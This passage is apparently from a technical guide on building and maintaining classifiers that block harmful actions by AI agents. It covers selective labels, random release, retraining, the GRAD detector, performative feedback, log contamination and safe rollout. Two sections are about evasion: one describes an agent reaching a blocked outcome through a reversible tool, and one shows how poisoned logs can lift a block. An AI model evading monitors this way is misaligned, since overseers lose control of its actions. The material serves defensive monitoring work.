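Later work shows that the difficulty depends on who makes the decision. A human reviewer may use information that isn't in the log, for example by phoning the supplier. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such information leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. An automatic block avoids this problem because it depends only on recorded features, but if it uses a fixed threshold, actions above the threshold have no chance of running. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that common corrections require every case to have some chance of being observed, and that this is rarely realistic.

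*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes cases where the data determine a classifier's performance exactly from cases where they only narrow it to a range. In the invented log, if the operator knew nothing about blocked actions, group A could contain anywhere from 0 to 2,000 harmful actions. The other groups contain 400 known harmful actions, so the recall from blocking group A could be anywhere from 0 to 83%. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, discusses new statistical methods for evaluation under selective labels, which Ben-Michael and colleagues demonstrated on criminal justice data.

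### Finding out what blocked actions would have done

An operator can review a random sample of blocked actions, run them in a sandbox, or let a small random share of them go ahead. The table compares these remedies for 20 actions from group A, using the costs from the invented example.

| Remedy | Direct cost for 20 actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 100 for reviewers' time | Reviewers may misjudge actions whose harm isn't visible |
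| Sandbox | Computing, plus building a realistic copy | Outside consequences don't occur |
| Real release | About 3,000 in damage | People suffer real harm |

Review is the best default because it's cheap and nothing dangerous runs, although a larger sample doesn't correct reviewers' systematic mistakes.

A sandbox works well for commands and file operations. The operator can run a blocked script on a copy of the file system and check what it deletes. But a sandbox doesn't show whether a bank account belongs to a fraudster, and it may miss harm that develops over weeks.

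A random release measures real outcomes. If the operator releases 1% of group A, about 20 actions run and about six do harm. Each released action represents 100 similar ones, so its weight is

weight = 1 / probability of release = 1 / 0.01 = 100.

From the six harmful actions, the operator estimates that the whole group contains 600. When the same weights are used in training, the tree again learns a score of 0.30. The weights also let the operator estimate recall, since 600 of an estimated 1,000 harmful actions are in the blocked group.

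These estimates are imprecise because the number of harmful actions released will usually vary by chance between 2 and 11, which would give estimates from 200 to 1,100. Manapat describes a version that releases more actions with scores near the threshold, where the decision is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. This reduces damage but makes the estimates less stable for the highest scores. A harmful action with a release probability of 0.1% has a weight of 1,000, so it alone would double the apparent harm in the invented log.

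Large weights can also mislead training, because the program may fit a few heavily weighted examples. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, add a penalty for this uncertainty. In simplified form, training minimises

average weighted loss + λ × √(variance of the weighted losses / *n*),

where *n* is the number of examples and the operator chooses λ. Their method improved results on several classification tasks, none of which involved agent actions.

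To calculate the weights later, the operator has to record each action's score, its probability of release, the decision the system would normally have made and the decision it actually made. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) also suggests using such a control group to choose thresholds, because automatic blocking hides the labels of blocked cases.

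Random release is unacceptable if the harm could be severe or irreversible, or if it would fall on people who haven't agreed to the risk. For example, an operator shouldn't release one in a hundred commands that would wipe a production database to improve a classifier. Group A contains only irreversible actions, so a release there is defensible only if the possible loss is small and the operator compensates whoever bears it. The operator might release only payments below 20, but the results would provide no direct evidence about larger payments.

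Attackers can exploit random release by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of release, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. The operator can prevent this by making one random decision per recipient and applying it to all later payments to that account. An attacker with many accounts would still get more chances.

### Choosing a repair

The right repair depends on whether the classifier still ranks actions correctly and whether the operator has new labels.

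Resetting the threshold takes the least work. Abbasi and colleagues tried this on the AgentDrift domains whose tools they had kept out of training. They used 200 unlabelled sessions from a new domain to set a threshold that reproduced the alert rate from familiar tools. The false-positive rate of the logistic regression with tools and behaviour fell from between 0.50 and 0.72 to between 0.22 and 0.31. But at an assumed attack rate of 2%, the GRU's recall dropped to between 0.12 and 0.27, because it ranked attacks poorly in the new domains and most of them scored below the new threshold.

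Raising the threshold to keep the alert rate constant is also risky, because if a wave of attacks caused the rise in alerts, the higher threshold would let some of those attacks through.

Recalibration uses labels to correct the probabilities but leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it can't help if safer actions now score above riskier ones. In the invented log, recalibrating with labels from the invoice workflow would lower group A's score from 0.30 to about 0.05. An operator without regular reviewers would then allow the group instead of blocking it, and save 270,000.

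Retraining can correct the order, but the operator has to decide how much old data to keep. Suppose reviewers have labelled the first tenth of the new period, in which group A contains 1,200 actions, 60 of them harmful. If the tree is trained on these alone, it learns the correct rate of 5%. If the operator adds the old log, in which 600 of the group's 2,000 actions were harmful, the tree learns a rate of 20.6%, and the system wrongly keeps blocking the group.

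A recent window has the opposite weakness, because it can omit rare harms. If a type of harm occurs five times in the full log, a random tenth of the log has a 59% chance of containing none of them. A compromise is to keep old examples but give them less weight. In the invented log, a weight of 0.1 for old actions would give group A a rate of 8.6%, just below the threshold for blocking. A feature that identifies the new workflow would be better.

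An operator can also send unfamiliar actions to review until reviewers have labeled enough of them. Suppose reviewers check the first 300 calls to `schedule_transfer` and find no harm. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the tool's rate of harm is about 3 / 300 = 1%, the level below which review isn't worthwhile. Reviewing these 300 calls costs 1,500, compared with 75,000 for all 15,000. But the first users of a tool may be unusually careful, so the operator should keep reviewing a sample of later calls.

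| Repair | New labels needed | What it can correct | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | None, or a few | Too many or too few alerts | Missing attacks if the ranking is poor |
| Recalibrate | A moderate number | Wrong probabilities | Leaving a wrong order in place |
| Retrain on recent actions | Many | Wrong order | Forgetting rare dangers |
| Retrain on old and new actions | Many | Wrong order | Learning outdated rates |
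| Add a new detector | Many, for each new task | Poor detection on new tasks | Choosing the wrong detector for an action |
| Review unfamiliar actions | None at first | Decisions on new tools | Too many reviews |

### GRAD: adding detectors without replacing old ones

*GRAD* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to learn new attacks without forgetting old ones. GRAD represents an agent's run as a graph whose links show the order of operations and possible relations between them, such as one writing something to memory and another reading it later. A neural network converts the graph to a risk score.

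When a new task arrives, GRAD updates a working copy of the network with labelled examples of that task and up to 100 stored examples of earlier ones. It then freezes a copy of the updated network and trains a small component on top of it. Together these form a new detector, and earlier detectors stay unchanged. To score a run, GRAD compares the run's operation types and graph size with the average for each task, then uses the detector for the closest match.

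Song and colleagues presented three datasets one after another, covering attacks split into innocent-looking steps, poisoned tool content and risks over several turns. The table shows average accuracy across all three after the last update. Forgetting is the average drop from the best accuracy on each dataset to the final accuracy.

| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Train one network on each new dataset in turn | 56.4% | 12.5 points |
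| Also keep a sample of old examples | 64.8% | 6.3 points |
| GRAD | 77.9% | 0.8 points |

GRAD outperformed keeping old examples by 13.1 percentage points, but by only 9.1 points when Song and colleagues weighted each family of related cases equally. Most of the lead came from two datasets. On poisoned tool content, GRAD led by only 3.8 points, and with equal weights it was behind by 6.7 points, although that difference could be due to chance.

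GRAD did not reliably recognise new families of attack. In a separate test on families left out of training, its accuracy was 51.1%, compared with 39.2% for keeping old examples. When each family was weighted equally, GRAD scored 47.5% and keeping old examples scored 53.5%. None of these figures is much better than tossing a coin. GRAD also always chooses one of its existing detectors, so it cannot flag a run that resembles none of the earlier tasks.

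The method needs labels for every new task, and its storage grows with each one, though three detectors took up only 7.7 megabytes. Song and colleagues tested live blocking with a separate, single detector instead of the growing collection. With an agent based on DeepSeek Flash, this detector reduced attack success from 35% to 0%, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 100% to 75%. With GLM-5.3-Flash, attack success fell from 30% to 10% and completion from 90% to 40%. Each figure comes from only 20 runs.

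### When the agent responds to the classifier

A classifier can change the behaviour it predicts. Suppose that in the invented log, whenever the operator blocks an action in group A, the agent achieves the same result with a reversible tool. Group A's 2,000 actions then move to group B, which now contains 10,000 actions, 800 of them harmful. A retrained tree correctly gives group B a score of 0.08. This is below the 9.1% threshold, so an operator without reviewers allows the whole group. All 1,000 harmful actions in the log now run, and if each still costs 500, the damage is the same as with no classifier.

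Long before machine learning, the economist Oskar Morgenstern raised a similar problem with economic forecasts. He argued that publishing a forecast changes what people do and so undermines the forecast (*Performative Prediction*, 2023). In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast.

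This condition fails when the operator blocks actions above a threshold score and counts blocked actions as harmless. With a score of 0.30, group A's actions are blocked and their harm rate appears to be 0, but with a score of 0 they are allowed and 30% cause harm. No score matches the rate it produces, so the retrained tree alternated between blocking and allowing the group.

Perdomo and colleagues introduced the modern theory, called performative prediction, in 2020. They call a classifier performatively stable if retraining it on data resulting from its own use would leave it unchanged. Repeated retraining leads to a stable classifier if, roughly, the data change only slightly when the classifier changes. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats attacks on classifiers as part of the same subject, because attackers also change their inputs to get a different decision.

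Stability doesn't guarantee usefulness. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives examples in which predictions match the resulting outcomes perfectly but explain none of the variation between cases. The agent that switches to reversible tools is a milder example, since the tree's score for group B is correct but blocking prevents no harm. The operator can detect such evasion by linking each blocked action to what the agent does next.

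### Contaminated logs

Retraining also lets anyone who can influence the log influence later decisions. If an outsider caused 5,000 additional harmless actions in group A, its rate of harm would fall from 30% to 8.6%, and an operator without reviewers would stop blocking the group's actions. Contamination can also be accidental, for example if staged attacks from a security test remain in the log as ordinary traffic.

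The operator can limit both problems by recording where every action and label came from, restricting who can change them, and capping how much weight any one user or sender has in training. A fixed test set with no automatic additions also helps. If a new classifier misses old attacks in that set that the previous one caught, the operator should inspect the recent training data before releasing the new classifier. These measures don't remove contamination already in the first log.

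### Releasing a new version

The operator should decide in advance what triggers a review of the classifier. A new agent model, tool or policy should always trigger one, even if the statistics look normal. Other reasonable triggers are a fall in tool coverage below 95%, a stability index above 0.25, a doubling of the alert rate, an unlikely result in a labelled sample, or a serious incident caused by an action that the classifier scored as safe. These numbers are starting points, and the operator should adjust them if they cause too many false alarms.

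A new version should first run in parallel with the old one, in the same kind of silent trial as before the classifier's first use. To compare the two versions, reviewers need to label only the actions on which the two disagree. Suppose this happens for 400 of 100,000 actions:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Only the old version flags the action | 20 | 230 |
| Only the new version flags the action | 40 | 110 |

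The new version catches 20 more harmful actions and raises 120 fewer false alarms. If both versions were equally good at catching harm, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time. Reviewers should also label a sample of the actions that neither version flagged, because the comparison leaves out harm that both missed.

The operator can then let the new version make the decisions in a small random share of sessions, perhaps 1%, to find out how agents and users react, and gradually increase the share if nothing goes wrong. Users also need a way to challenge a wrong block. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on payment fraud, calls for human review, ways to correct mistakes and checks for unequal effects on different groups of buyers. Successful complaints also provide labels, but only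 for the users who complain.

To make it quick to roll back to the previous version, the operator should store each classifier together with its thresholds, calibration function and the code that calculates its features, and log which version produced each score. An old classifier may give meaningless scores if it runs with new feature code. The operator should also set the conditions for rollback before the release, such as a limit on alerts per hour or on confirmed harm among allowed actions.

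Going back to the old classifier can't undo a payment or restore a deleted file, so actions with severe consequences should move to the new classifier last. The old classifier may also be unsuitable if the agent has since gained a tool that wasn't in its training data. In that case, the operator can restore the old classifier for familiar tools and send all calls to the new tool to a person.
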